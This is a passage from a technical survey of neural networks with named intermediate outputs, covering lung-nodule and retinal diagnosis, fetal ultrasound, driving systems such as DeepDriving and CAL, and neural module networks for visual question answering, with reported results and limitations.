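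The tissue map can leave out information that other diagnoses need. De Fauw and colleagues point out that one label per point can't represent continuous properties such as the degree of inflammation, and they suggest extra channels for diseases such as glaucoma.

### Named findings for lung nodules

Shen, Han and colleagues, in *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network* (2018; journal version 2019), used LIDC-IDRI to predict whether a lung nodule is malignant. Their network, HSCNN, also predicts five yes-or-no findings. They left out spiculation (spikes at the edge) and lobulation (a lumpy outline), which are known to be informative, because some of the labels were inconsistent.

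The table compares HSCNN's accuracy on each finding with that of always giving the more common answer. All figures are in per cent.

| Finding | Always the common answer | HSCNN accuracy | HSCNN AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calcification | 88.3 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| Solid texture | 87.8 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| Sharp margin | 61.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 |
| Stands out from surroundings | 63.1 | 71.9 | 80.3 |
| Round shape | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.8 |

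The output for roundness is little better than a guess. Accuracy for texture is lower than a constant answer would achieve, partly because the training loss gives extra weight to the rarer label, but the AUC shows that the output is informative.

The named findings look like inputs to the malignancy prediction, but they aren't. If h is the set of shared image features, each finding j has its own branch with a hidden layer of 64 unnamed numbers, uⱼ. The finding cⱼ and the malignancy prediction y are

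cⱼ = aⱼ(uⱼ), y = f(h, u₁, …, u₅)

The function f receives the image features and the five hidden layers but not the findings themselves. HSCNN therefore uses the findings as auxiliary supervision, although the hidden layers tie the malignancy prediction more closely to the findings than a plain shared network would. Shen and colleagues show one nodule whose malignancy the network predicted correctly despite getting four findings wrong, and another whose malignancy it got wrong even though all five findings were correct.

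Adding the finding branches to the network raised the AUC for malignancy from 84.7% to 85.6%. Accuracy rose from 83.4% to 84.2%, and the share of malignant nodules detected rose from 66.8% to 70.5%. The AUC improved in all four test groups, by 0.6 to 1.2 points. However, the branches make the network larger, and there was no test of equally large branches without labels.

"Malignant" here means that radiologists strongly suspected cancer, because LIDC-IDRI doesn't record what the nodules turned out to be. The same radiologists rated both the findings and the suspicion of cancer, which probably makes the findings look more predictive than they would be for confirmed cancers.

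### X-Caps

LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci (2019), in *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses*, removed the direct route from image features to malignancy. Their network, X-Caps, represents each of six attributes, including spiculation and lobulation, with a capsule, a vector of 16 numbers that the network treats as a single unit. The vector's magnitude gives the attribute's score. A final layer predicts malignancy from the six capsules alone.

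In the original capsule network, CapsNet, each lower-level capsule divides its influence among the capsules above it, which suits mutually exclusive answers, such as digits. A nodule can be both round and sharp-edged, so X-Caps lets a lower capsule contribute fully to several attributes. It also learns the spread of the radiologists' malignancy scores, not just their average, so training penalises a confident answer about a nodule on which they disagreed.

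X-Caps reached 86.4% accuracy on malignancy, compared with 77.0% for CapsNet and 87.1% for the better of two networks without named attributes. Its accuracy fell to 80.7% without the changed routing, and to 83.1% with average scores instead of the spread of scores.

LaLonde and colleagues also report better results than HSCNN's, but they scored predictions differently. They removed nodules with an average malignancy score of 3 and counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point on the five-point scale. A prediction of 3, the midpoint, was therefore correct for nodules scored either 2 or 4. The attribute figures are equally hard to compare. X-Caps scored 93.1% for texture, but about 88% of the annotations that Shen and colleagues selected had a texture score of 4 or 5, so always predicting 5 would score nearly as well on those annotations.

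The capsules also carry information beyond their named attributes. Suppose a capsule had only two numbers, and the final layer added them. The capsules (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) both have length 1, so they give the same attribute score, but they contribute 1.4 and 0.2 to the malignancy score. Training ties the length to the radiologists' ratings and leaves the direction free to help with the diagnosis. It also requires the network to reconstruct the nodule from the capsules, which further encourages it to store unnamed details there. Proto-Caps, a later network that Gallée (2024) evaluates in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, adds example images to the attribute scores, so a reader can see what a nodule with that score looks like.

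### Which outputs a doctor can correct

| System | Input to the final stage | Wiring | Effect of correcting a named output |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Fauw and colleagues | Tissue labels only | Bottleneck | The answer can change |
| HSCNN | Image features and hidden layers | Auxiliary supervision | None |
| X-Caps | Six capsules of 16 numbers | Bottleneck with unnamed content | Depends on how the capsule is changed |

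Only the retinal system gives doctors a straightforward way to correct an intermediate output. A doctor could relabel a region and rerun the classification network, though relabeling it across many slices would take time. In X-Caps, one could shorten the "spiculation" capsule's vector to lower its score, but the vector's direction would still encode whatever else the network had stored in it. None of the three papers reports how often a correction fixes a wrong answer.

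### Successive stages for fetal ultrasound

Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, combined a tissue map with a list of findings and tested corrections. Sonographers need a standard view to measure a fetus. For the thigh bone, both ends must be visible, and the bone must lie at less than 45° to the horizontal and fill more than half of the image. The system classifies an image as showing the head, abdomen, thigh bone or cervix, and determines whether the view meets the standard.

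One network outlines the organs. A second predicts 27 properties, such as symmetry, angle and how clearly each organ is visible, and a third uses these properties to choose among eight possible answers. Each network trains separately on correct labels for the previous stage, so errors in the final answer can't change what the properties mean.

The property network receives the image multiplied by each organ's probability map, because an outline doesn't show how clear an organ is. Unlike in the retinal system, image texture therefore reaches the second network, so a change of scanner would probably affect that network as well as the segmentation stage.

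The next table gives accuracy in per cent. Some classes are rare, and only 65 of the 2,666 images show a standard view of the head.

| System | All images | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar network, trained end to end | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Properties only | 86.7 | 59.2 |
| Segmentation only | 89.9 | 63.1 |
| Full system | 88.6 | 66.5 |

Segmentation accounts for much of the gain. Adding the properties improved results on rare classes but slightly lowered accuracy over all images.

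Lin and colleagues also checked whether the visibility scores depend on the right organ. They painted over an organ with nearby texture, which should bring its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, down to zero. For the umbilical vein, the average score was 0.15 without the segmentation stage and 0.02 with it. For the stomach, it was 0.68 without the stage and 0.54 with it, so even the full system often scored the stomach as visible after it had been painted over. This test shows more directly than accuracy whether a score measures what it is named for, because a network can predict visibility correctly from the rest of the image.

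Replacing the predicted outlines with correct ones raised accuracy only from 88.6% to 89.0%, probably because most outlines were already good. Correcting properties one at a time helped the full system more than the version without segmentation. Clinicians in a pilot test found the outlines useful for quick decisions, but Lin and colleagues consider the properties much easier to correct.

### Whether doctors decide better

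An accurate system with readable outputs may still not help a doctor decide. Isolating the effect of a tissue map requires comparing doctors who see only the diagnosis with doctors who also see the map. Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for retinal scans in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*. Thirty optometrists each assessed ten cases without AI, ten with an AI diagnosis, and ten with an AI diagnosis and a tissue map.

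*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a similar comparison for fetal ultrasound. Nine sonographers and one trainee doctor estimated the age of the fetus from 65 images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's prediction, and 14.3 days with both the prediction and an explanation of it. Most of the improvement clearly came with the prediction. The further change with the explanation was not significant (p = 0.6), though a small benefit would be easy to miss with ten participants.

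Two reviews from 2026 disagree about how often researchers test explanations. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* found some form of validation in 52% of studies, and validation by experts or users in 28%. Among its ultrasound studies, 72% had validated their explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* found that only 17 of 387 studies did more than present an explanation. The two reviews cover different studies and probably apply different standards. Both include many post-hoc explanations, which analyse a trained network without changing its design, so neither review shows how often researchers have tested named layers with doctors.

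## Driving and robot control through named quantities and maps

A driving system has to steer several times per second, usually with nobody checking its intermediate outputs. The earliest deep driving system with a named layer sent that layer's outputs to a controller, a short program that computes steering, throttle and brake commands. The controller's formulas only work if the output called "distance to the car ahead" is actually that distance.

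### Three designs of 2015

Most self-driving cars of the time used separate components to detect lanes, cars, signs and pedestrians, then combined the results into a model of the whole scene before choosing an action. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) call this mediated perception in *DeepDriving*. They argue that it solves a harder problem than driving requires, because the next action consists only of a direction and a speed, and most of the detected objects don't affect it.

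The opposite approach, behaviour reflex, maps pixels straight to a steering angle. It dates from the late 1980s, and its training data are easy to collect because one only has to record what a human driver sees and does. But drivers can respond differently to the same situation. For example, one may overtake a slow car on the left and another on the right. A network trained to minimise squared error on both examples would output the average of their steering angles and drive straight into the slow car.

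Chen and colleagues proposed direct perception, a design between these two. A network predicts a few affordance indicators, which are named quantities directly relevant to action, and a hand-written controller uses them to control the vehicle.

### DeepDriving's indicators and training data

DeepDriving has 13 indicators for driving on a motorway with up to three lanes. One is the angle between the car's heading and the road. Seven apply while the car is inside a lane: four distances to lane markings, and the distances to the nearest cars ahead in its own lane and the lanes on either side. The other five apply while the car straddles a marking, as when changing lanes. An indicator that doesn't apply, such as the distance to a car in a lane that doesn't exist, takes an "inactive" value.

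The network is an AlexNet with an extra fully connected layer and 13 outputs. It learned from 484,815 screenshots of TORCS, an open-source racing game, recorded during 12 hours of human driving. The game supplied the exact value of every indicator, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The driver sometimes left the road or hit other cars on purpose, because good driving alone would have given the network no examples of these situations.

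### One control step

The controller steers towards the centre line of the chosen lane:

steer = C × (angle − dist_center / road_width)

C is a coefficient that depends on the driving conditions. In the example below, dist_center is positive if the car is left of the centre line, angle is positive if the car points to the right of the road's direction, and a positive command steers left.

Suppose the car is in the right-hand lane of a road 8 metres wide, with two lanes of 4 metres. The network outputs 1.4 m to the lane's left marking, 2.6 m to its right marking, and a heading 0.05 radians (about 3°) to the left. The car is therefore 0.6 m left of the centre line, and the command is

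C × (−0.05 − 0.6/8) = −0.125 C

so the car steers gently to the right. On test tracks, the average error was 0.033 radians for the angle and about 0.16 m for the markings of the car's own lane. Errors of this size would change the number in brackets by 0.033 and at most 0.02, so the car would still steer to the right.

If the network also outputs 15 m to a car ahead and the left lane is free, the controller changes lanes by switching to the centre line of the left lane, which is 3.4 m to the left of the car. The same formula gives C × (−0.05 + 3.4/8) = 0.375 C, a stronger turn to the left. If a person overwrote the 15 m with 60 m, the controller would return to the first command. DeepDriving is a bottleneck because the controller receives only the indicators and the car's own speed.

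If no lane is free, the controller slows down. Its target speed is

v = v_max × (1 − exp(−c · dist / v_max − d))

where dist is the distance to the car ahead, and c and d are constants that the designers calibrate. With a maximum of 72 km/h, and invented values of 1 per second for c and 0 for d, the target is 38 km/h at 15 m and 16 km/h at 5 m. The average error for the distance to the car ahead was 4.7 m. At a true distance of 15 m, an error of that size would make the target 29 or 45 km/h. The controller repeats all this ten times per second, so a single bad estimate has little time to do harm.

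### Tests in the game and on real images

Chen and colleagues report that DeepDriving drove in the game without any collision. Its estimates were reliable for cars up to 30 m away and became noisier beyond that, where a car covers only a few pixels.

They also trained a network to map images directly to steering. It followed the lane easily on an empty track, but in traffic it steered erratically and often hit the cars ahead, even on the track where it had been trained. This fits their argument about averaging, but the comparison was uneven because the steering network had learned from fewer images, just over 80,000. When they trained the indicator network on a similar number, its average error for the car ahead rose from 4.7 m to 8.6 m, and they don't report how well that version drove.

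The real-world tests used recorded video and images and involved no driving. On video from a smartphone in a car, the network trained on the game identified the correct lane and recognised lane changes, but there were no measurements to check its distances against. Chen and colleagues therefore trained new networks on KITTI, a set of street images with laser measurements, to locate the nearest car in front, to the left and to the right. The average position error was 6.3 m, about the same as for a standard car detector whose boxes they converted to distances. These tests measured only concept accuracy, so how well the controller would drive a real car from such outputs remained unknown.

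The list of indicators also depends on the type of road. Most streets in KITTI have no lane markings, so most of the 13 indicators would have been meaningless there. To get real labels more cheaply, *Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Vianney and Cao, 2019) later trained a network on Google Street View images with road attributes from OpenStreetMap.

### Indicators for city streets

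City driving involves traffic lights and junctions, which a motorway controller does not need to handle. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger, 2018) uses six indicators chosen for city driving.

| Indicator | Values | Depends on the route command |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard stop | yes or no | No |
| Red traffic light | yes or no | No |
| Speed sign | none, 30, 60 or 90 km/h | No |
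| Distance to the car ahead | 0 to 50 m | No |
| Angle to the road | −π to π | Yes |
| Distance to the centre line | −2 to 2 m | Yes |

Their system, CAL, also receives a command from a route planner to go left, right or straight. At a junction, the distance to the centre line depends on which way the car is going, so the network has three sets of outputs for the last two indicators, and the command selects one. Predicting all three and letting the controller choose would be harder, because the lanes that the car doesn't take soon leave the camera's view.

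CAL computes features with a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet and predicts every indicator except the speed sign from several recent frames. Using several frames instead of one reduced the error in the angle by 74%. CAL was trained on about 240,000 labeled images from CARLA, a simulator of city driving.

The controller is always in one of five states, in order of priority: hazard stop, red light, over the speed limit, following and cruising. It brakes fully if the probability of a hazard exceeds 0.7, and more gently if the probability of a red light exceeds 0.9. Sauer and colleagues set the hazard threshold lower because missing a pedestrian is worse than stopping for no reason. A probability gives more information than a yes or no, but a person can still read both its value and the rule that uses it.

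### CAL against imitation

CARLA has two towns, and CAL was trained only in the first. The main comparison is with conditional imitation learning, in which a network receives the same kind of route command but outputs the steering and speed controls directly. Each cell gives the percentage of trips completed, with imitation learning first and CAL second.

| Task | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
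|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 95 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 97 / 93 | 80 / 94 |
| One turn | 89 / 97 | 90 / 96 | 59 / 82 | 48 / 72 |
| Several turns | 86 / 92 | 84 / 90 | 40 / 70 | 44 / 68 |
| Several turns, with traffic | 83 / 83 | 82 / 82 | 38 / 64 | 42 / 64 |

In the training town, CAL was only slightly better than imitation learning, and with traffic the two were equal. In the new town, CAL completed 64% of trips through traffic and imitation learning completed 38%, which the paper's abstract reports as a 68% relative improvement. This is probably because CAL's controller has nothing to relearn in a new town, since keeping to the centre of a lane takes the same calculation everywhere.

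A modular pipeline, which reconstructs more of the scene, completed slightly more of the harder trips than CAL in the training town under new weather, but only 24% of them in the new town under familiar weather.

CAL differs from imitation networks in more than its named layer. Its use of several frames and its carefully tuned controller also helped, and Sauer and colleagues didn't test an imitation network with the same frames.

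In the new town with traffic, CAL drove 26.5 km per collision with a pedestrian, compared with 1.9 km for imitation learning. For collisions with cars, the distances were 2.0 km and 0.6 km. CAL did slightly worse with static objects, at 0.36 km against 0.40 km. It was thus much safer around the hazards covered by its "hazard stop" labels, which include cars and pedestrians but not poles or railings. Part of the static count comes from the car sliding along a railing, which keeps adding to the count until the sliding stops.

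Imitation did better than CAL on only one task, the straight road in the new town. CAL did worse there because, in one kind of weather, tree shadows on the street distorted its estimate of the distance to the centre line, and the car sometimes drifted off the road. An engineer could trace the drift to that estimate, but with an imitation network would have seen only a wrong steering angle.

### A map of the road

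A map can hold much more information than a few numbers, which can't describe every street. In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018) wanted to train a system in simulation and then use it on a real vehicle. Simulated streets look different from real ones, so the researchers placed a map between the camera and the part of the system that decides where to drive.

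1. A segmentation network labels every pixel "road" or "not road". It was trained on Cityscapes, the real street photographs that Losch and colleagues also used for their named layers.
2. A second network, the driving policy, receives this map and a route command. It outputs the directions to two waypoints, 5 m and 20 m away. It learned from 28 hours of automatic driving in CARLA.
3. A simple controller steers towards the nearer waypoint.

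People can read both the segmentation map and the waypoints, and the map is the only information the policy receives from the camera. Müller and colleagues trained the policy in the simulator on the segmentation network's actual output instead of perfect maps, so that it could learn to handle the network's mistakes.

They then put the system on a one-fifth-scale robotic truck without further training. The truck had to follow a real road for 10 to 50 m from 11 starting points.

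| Input to the driving policy | Trials completed |
|---|---|
| Camera image (best version) | 27% |
| Road map | 82% |
| Road map, with varied training images | 100% |

On three longer routes totalling 2.8 km, the truck missed four of 23 turns at the first attempt and needed rescuing once, when it got stuck on a kerb.

The map-based system had an advantage unrelated to names, because its segmentation network was trained on real photographs, while the policies that received camera images were trained only in simulation. When Müller and colleagues trained a segmentation network on simulated images instead, its mIoU was 97.5% in simulation and 56.7% on real images, compared with 92.2% and 87.4% after training on Cityscapes. The named layer let the system use this real data, because Cityscapes has labels for roads but not for steering. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show that a policy would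 still need the map if it could train on real driving.

The waypoints also helped, since in simulation a policy that received the same map but output steering and throttle instead performed poorly overall. The choice of waypoint depends mostly on the road, while how to steer towards it depends on the vehicle.

### Adding maps to the image

Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, tested whether such maps help when the system also keeps the camera image. They used three video game tasks: driving through a city, riding a dirt bike on a trail, and fighting enemies in a maze. Some agents received only the image. Others also received maps of depth, object classes, motion (optical flow) and, except in the maze game, surface colour without lighting (albedo).

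With perfect maps from the game engine, the success rate roughly doubled on both driving tasks, and the number of enemies killed rose by more than 20%. Maps predicted from the image by a small network also improved results significantly. Depth and object classes helped most, while motion and albedo helped less. Motion might have mattered more if the driving agents had controlled their speed, which a separate controller kept constant.

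Predicted maps add no information to the image, so Zhou and colleagues tested why they help by training an agent with the same network structure but without map labels. This agent needed about ten times as much training data to match the agent with predicted maps. On the city streets used for training, the success rates were 97% without map labels and 100% with predicted maps. The difference appeared only on new streets, which suggests that the map labels kept the agent from relying on details of the training streets.

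This wiring is a side channel, so correcting a map would not necessarily change the action. Zhou and colleagues don't report such corrections.

### Features from named tasks

In *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies*, Sax, Emi and colleagues (2018) took 20 networks, each trained on a named task such as estimating distance or classifying objects. They froze each network and passed its internal features, rather than its readable output, to an agent that learned by trial and error. The agents moved through three-dimensional scans of real buildings and had to find a wooden crate, explore as much space as possible, or reach given coordinates.

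Agents that learned from raw pixels did well in the training buildings, but in new ones they were rarely better than blind agents, which received the same fixed picture at every step. Agents with suitable features did much better. A follow-up, *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019), measured the difference on a task in which agents had to reach given coordinates. It scored them by SPL, which gives full credit only for arriving by the shortest path. After training in four buildings, agents scored 0.65 in new buildings with features for surface curvature and 0.46 with raw pixels. In a larger experiment, agents with mid-level features needed 15% of the training frames to match the final reward of agents trained from pixels. With eight training buildings, they matched what the pixel-trained agents achieved with 72.

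The best features depended on the task. Features from object classification were best for finding the crate, and features from distance estimation were best for exploring. Neither did particularly well on the other task. A set of four features, chosen without knowing the task, came close to the best single feature on each task.

Sax and colleagues also found that, in a second simulator, the advantage in generalisation disappeared when they varied the wall textures during training to resemble those in the test. Named tasks thus seem to have made up for a lack of variety in the training data, much as part labels made up for having few photographs of a bird.

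The five systems therefore differ in how much of what they use a person can read.

| System | What the acting part receives from the camera | Readable? | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDriving | 13 indicators | Yes | Bottleneck |
| CAL | 6 indicators | Yes | Bottleneck |
| Müller and colleagues | Road map | Yes | Bottleneck |
| Zhou and colleagues | Image and several maps | Only the maps | Side channel |
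| Sax and colleagues | Features of networks trained on named tasks | No | No named layer |

Someone inspecting an agent built by Sax and colleagues can learn that it uses distance features, but not what distance it has estimated to the wall ahead.

### Missing hazards and accumulating errors

A bottleneck prevents the system from reacting to anything its designers left out. DeepDriving has no indicator for pedestrians, so if someone stepped onto the motorway, the controller would keep its speed unless the network mistook the person for a car. More training images would not help, whereas an end-to-end network could learn to brake from examples of drivers braking.

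Müller and colleagues note that their map omits lane markings, signs, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The policy could still learn to drive around a lorry, because the lorry leaves a gap in the road area, but a red light and a green one give the same map. Adding more classes would help but require more labels, though perhaps fewer than expected. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) tested which classes a policy needs and how precisely someone has to outline them, and reports state-of-the-art driving in simulation with orders of magnitude less annotation. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) still used a hand-made list of affordances, but describes doing without one as the ultimate goal, because such lists are hard to extend to new situations.

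Errors also pass from one stage to the next. Suppose a system detects a car, estimates its distance and then decides whether to brake. If each stage is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and no stage can correct an earlier mistake, all three are right only about 86% of the time. Direct perception shortens this chain by predicting the distance in one step.

Errors matter more when they persist. If the estimated distance to the centre line is 0.5 m too high in one frame and 0.5 m too low in the next, the steering corrections mostly cancel. If tree shadows make it 0.5 m too high in every frame, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, which leaves the car 0.5 m off centre. The car then has an unusual view of the road, which may make the next estimate worse. Sauer and colleagues prepared the network for such views by including images from cameras 50 cm to the left and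 right of the centre. Müller and colleagues trained the policy on imperfect maps, which also helps, but only with the kinds of mistakes that occur in training.

### Driving systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems still produce named quantities, but the systems with public descriptions seldom force all information through them. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes robotaxi software whose components exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of unnamed numbers, so training can pass errors back through the whole system. The software also produces structured outputs such as objects, their attributes and a graph of the road. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) also shows objects next to sensor embeddings among the inputs to later stages. In the terms used for the older designs, this looks like a side channel.

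EMMA, a research model from Waymo, is closer to auxiliary supervision. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, it maps camera images directly to several outputs, including the planned path, the objects in the scene and the elements of the road. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows that EMMA also receives a command such as "turn left" and outputs future waypoints, two features it shares with the 2018 systems. A planned path is readable in almost any architecture, but it shows only where the car is meant to go, not why.

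Companies disagree about how far to adopt end-to-end driving systems. Understanding AI reports that Tesla has replaced its older code with an end-to-end design. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software argues that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. He was talking about competitors, so his assessment isn't neutral.

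Written reasoning is the newest kind of readable intermediate output. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short explanation linking its decision to causes in the scene, then generates a path. Further training improved the consistency between the explanation and the path by 37%. However, the model can drive without using the explanation. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, the part that generates the path has access to the internal values the model stored while processing the images and the car's recent motion, as well as the text.

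Some driving models are trained to write their reasoning before they plan a path, but the reasoning seems to have little effect on the plan. In the experiments in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them a lot. The paper suggests that the reasoning is a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan. Its experiments didn't include Alpamayo-R1, whose training rewards consistency between the reasoning and the path. But consistency alone wouldn't show that the reasoning influenced the path, since the two can match without one affecting the other.

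Language has a smaller role in Waymo (2026). A vision-language model only gives the main driving system "hints" about unusual situations, because such models are too slow for real-time control and judge space too poorly.

Other researchers look for named quantities in networks that were not designed to have them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a finished network's features to test whether they contain, say, the distance to the car ahead. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to read out a driving network's plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. This is a post-hoc explanation, and a successful probe shows that the features contain the information, but not that the network uses it to steer.

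*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) both finds and changes concepts inside end-to-end driving models. It reports that these models often rely on correlations that don't reflect real causes. Adjusting the models' internal values while they run, without retraining, raised their scores on a standard driving measure and replaced some risky manoeuvres with safer ones.

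## Question answering with networks assembled from modules

Questions about images vary too much for a system to output the same few quantities every time, as a driving system can because its task never changes. Answering "what colour is the truck?" requires finding one object and naming its colour, while answering "Is there a red shape above a circle?" requires finding two kinds of thing and comparing their positions. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) assembled a new network for each question from a stock of small reusable networks called modules. Each module's output has a name, such as "circle" or "above", and a person can look at it.

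### One question, five modules

The system first runs an ordinary grammar parser on the question and keeps only the central words, so "what colour is the truck?" becomes color(truck). Fixed rules then turn this expression into a layout, which specifies the modules and how they connect.

Most modules pass each other attention maps, which are grids with one value for each location in the image. The table uses the names from *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017), which are easier to follow than the originals.

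| Module | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Image features | Map | Mark everything red |
| Transform | One map | Map | Shift the marked area upwards |
| Combine | Two maps | Map | Keep places marked in both |
| Describe | One map and image features | Answer | Name the colour there |
| Measure | One map | Answer | Check whether anything is marked |

Suppose an image has a 3×3 grid with a red square at the top centre, a blue circle in the middle and a red triangle at the bottom left. For "is there a red shape above a circle?", the layout is

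measure[is](combine[and](find[red], transform[above](find[circle])))

and the modules should do the following (the values are invented):

1. Find[red] outputs 0.9 at the top centre, 0.8 at the bottom left and almost 0 elsewhere.
2. Find[circle] outputs 0.9 in the middle.
3. Transform[above] takes the circle's map and moves the high value to the top centre.
4. Combine[and] compares this map with the one for red and keeps only the top centre.
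5. Measure[is] detects that something is left and outputs "yes".

The system learns only from questions, images and answers, so nothing in the training data specifies what any of these maps should look like. Andreas and colleagues stress that the module names are a notational convenience. Find[circle] starts with random weights. It should come to detect circles because the same weights are used for every question that mentions a circle, and detecting circles is the one function that helps answer all of them.

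How much a person can correct depends on the question. Measure receives only a map, so erasing the last marked place should change its answer from "yes" to "no". Describe is a side channel because it also receives image features. Its map determines where the network looks, as the part positions do in PANDA, so a person can move the map to the right truck but still can't correct the colour.

The final answer combines the modules' prediction with that of an LSTM, which bypasses the modules and reads the whole question. This helps because the parser drops details (it treats "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" alike, although the answers should be "kite" and "kites") and because some answers are easy to guess, such as brown for the color of a bear.

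On SHAPES, a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about simple coloured shapes, the system was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a network without modules. Its accuracy on the longest questions did not drop when training excluded them. On VQA's questions about photographs, the full system reached 54.8% accuracy. The modules alone reached 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of an LSTM that received no image.

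### The CLEVR benchmark

Much of the later work used the CLEVR dataset. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) wanted a test that models couldn't pass by exploiting biases in the data, as they often could with existing datasets. The dataset's 100,000 computer-generated images show cubes, spheres and cylinders in a few sizes, colours and materials, with about ten questions per image. According to *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022), software generates the questions from 90 families, each with its own program template.

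Every question comes with the correct program. The program for "what color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" selects large things, then metal things, then spheres, moves to the right, selects cubes and reads off the color. These programs can serve as labels for the layout, but they don't label the image regions that each step should mark.

### Learned layouts and generic modules

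The original parser didn't work on CLEVR's long questions. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a recurrent network that reads the question and outputs a sequence of modules. Their system, N2NMN, also gives each module a weighted average of the question's word vectors, much as Anderson and colleagues averaged region vectors. The weights determine which words the module uses, so a single "find" module can look for anything the question mentions, and rare words no longer need their own modules.

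Choosing a layout is a discrete decision, so ordinary backpropagation can't improve it. Hu and colleagues first trained N2NMN to imitate layouts derived from CLEVR's programs, which gave 78.9% accuracy, then let it try other layouts and rewarded those that led to right answers. This raised accuracy to 83.7%, so the layouts it had imitated weren't the best ones for these modules. Without any layouts to imitate, N2NMN reached only 69.0%.

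Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, also trained a program generator but replaced specialised modules with ones that share a generic design and pass on large blocks of features instead of maps. Accuracy rose to 96.9%, but the intermediate outputs were no longer readable. Tracing the answer back through the network can still produce a picture that estimates which parts of the image influenced a step. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, found such pictures unreliable. When they changed a later module from identifying colour to identifying size, the picture for an earlier step changed too, although that step's output can't depend on later modules.

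### Maps that stay readable

For TbD-net, Mascharka and colleagues kept the program generator and redesigned the modules. Every step that locates objects has to output a single map. The next module multiplies the image features by this map, so its output has to depend on what the previous step marked. The "and" and "or" modules have no learned weights. At each position, "and" takes the smaller of the two input maps' values and "or" takes the larger.

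TbD-net also gives each place in its attention maps its own value between 0 and 1, so a car's value doesn't depend on how many cars there are. Many attention networks instead make all the values in a map add up to 1, so one car gets a value of 1 but two cars get 0.5 each.

Mascharka and colleagues used the attention maps to find and correct two faults in the network. The maps had faint marks on empty background, which the researchers reduced by penalising attention, and blurred boundaries between neighbouring objects, which they fixed with a finer grid. Together the changes raised accuracy from 98.7% to 99.1%. The penalty alone had lowered it by 0.2 points, so the gain came from the finer grid.

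### Soft layouts

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, removed the need for program labels by making the layout continuous. At each step, their Stack-NMN runs every module and averages the results:

new memory = Σ_m w_m × (memory after running module m)

The memory is a stack of attention maps, and each module takes the most recent ones. The weights w_m sum to 1 and depend on the question. Because a small change in the weights changes the answer only slightly, backpropagation can train the layout along with everything else. After training without program labels, over 98% of the weight at a typical step was on one module. The average is therefore close to a layout with one module per step, although keeping only the top module at each step lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 90.0%.

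Stack-NMN merges "count", "exists" and "describe" into a single answering module that receives image features. In N2NMN, counting depended only on the attention map, so this change allowed answers to counting questions to draw on information beyond the map.

### Accuracy with and without program labels

Two networks of the same period had no modules at all. FiLM uses the question to adjust each feature channel of an image network:

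new channel = max(0, γ × channel + β)

The network computes γ and β from the question, so a question about red things can strengthen some channels and suppress others, but the channels have no names. MAC runs a series of identical steps, which *Multimodal Intelligence* (2019) describes as keeping instructions and memory separate. Each step attends to certain words in the question and regions of the image. Users can view both, but no step has a defined function such as "find" or "count".

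The table gives accuracy on CLEVR in per cent. People scored 92.6%.

| System | Passed between modules | With program labels | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original module network | Maps | 72.1 | – |
| N2NMN | Maps | 83.7 | 69.0 |
| Johnson and colleagues' generic modules | Features | 96.9 | Training failed |
| TbD-net | Mostly maps | 99.1 | Not possible |
| Stack-NMN | Maps | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| FiLM | No modules | – | 97.6 |
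| MAC | No modules | – | 98.9 |

Mascharka and colleagues list 88.8% for N2NMN, which appears to be its score on one type of question. Some of Stack-NMN's lead over N2NMN may come from newer image features.

On CLEVR, making a network's steps readable did not reduce its accuracy when every training question came with a correct program. Without programs, the best module network was six percentage points less accurate than MAC, which does not need them.

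### Does "find" find?

In N2NMN, a module's map could already differ from what the module's name suggested. In one example, a "find" module that should have located a red metal object also used the word "right", which only the next step needed. Searching the left half of the image first was useful because the next step would look to the right of the object, but the resulting map no longer shows all the red metal objects.

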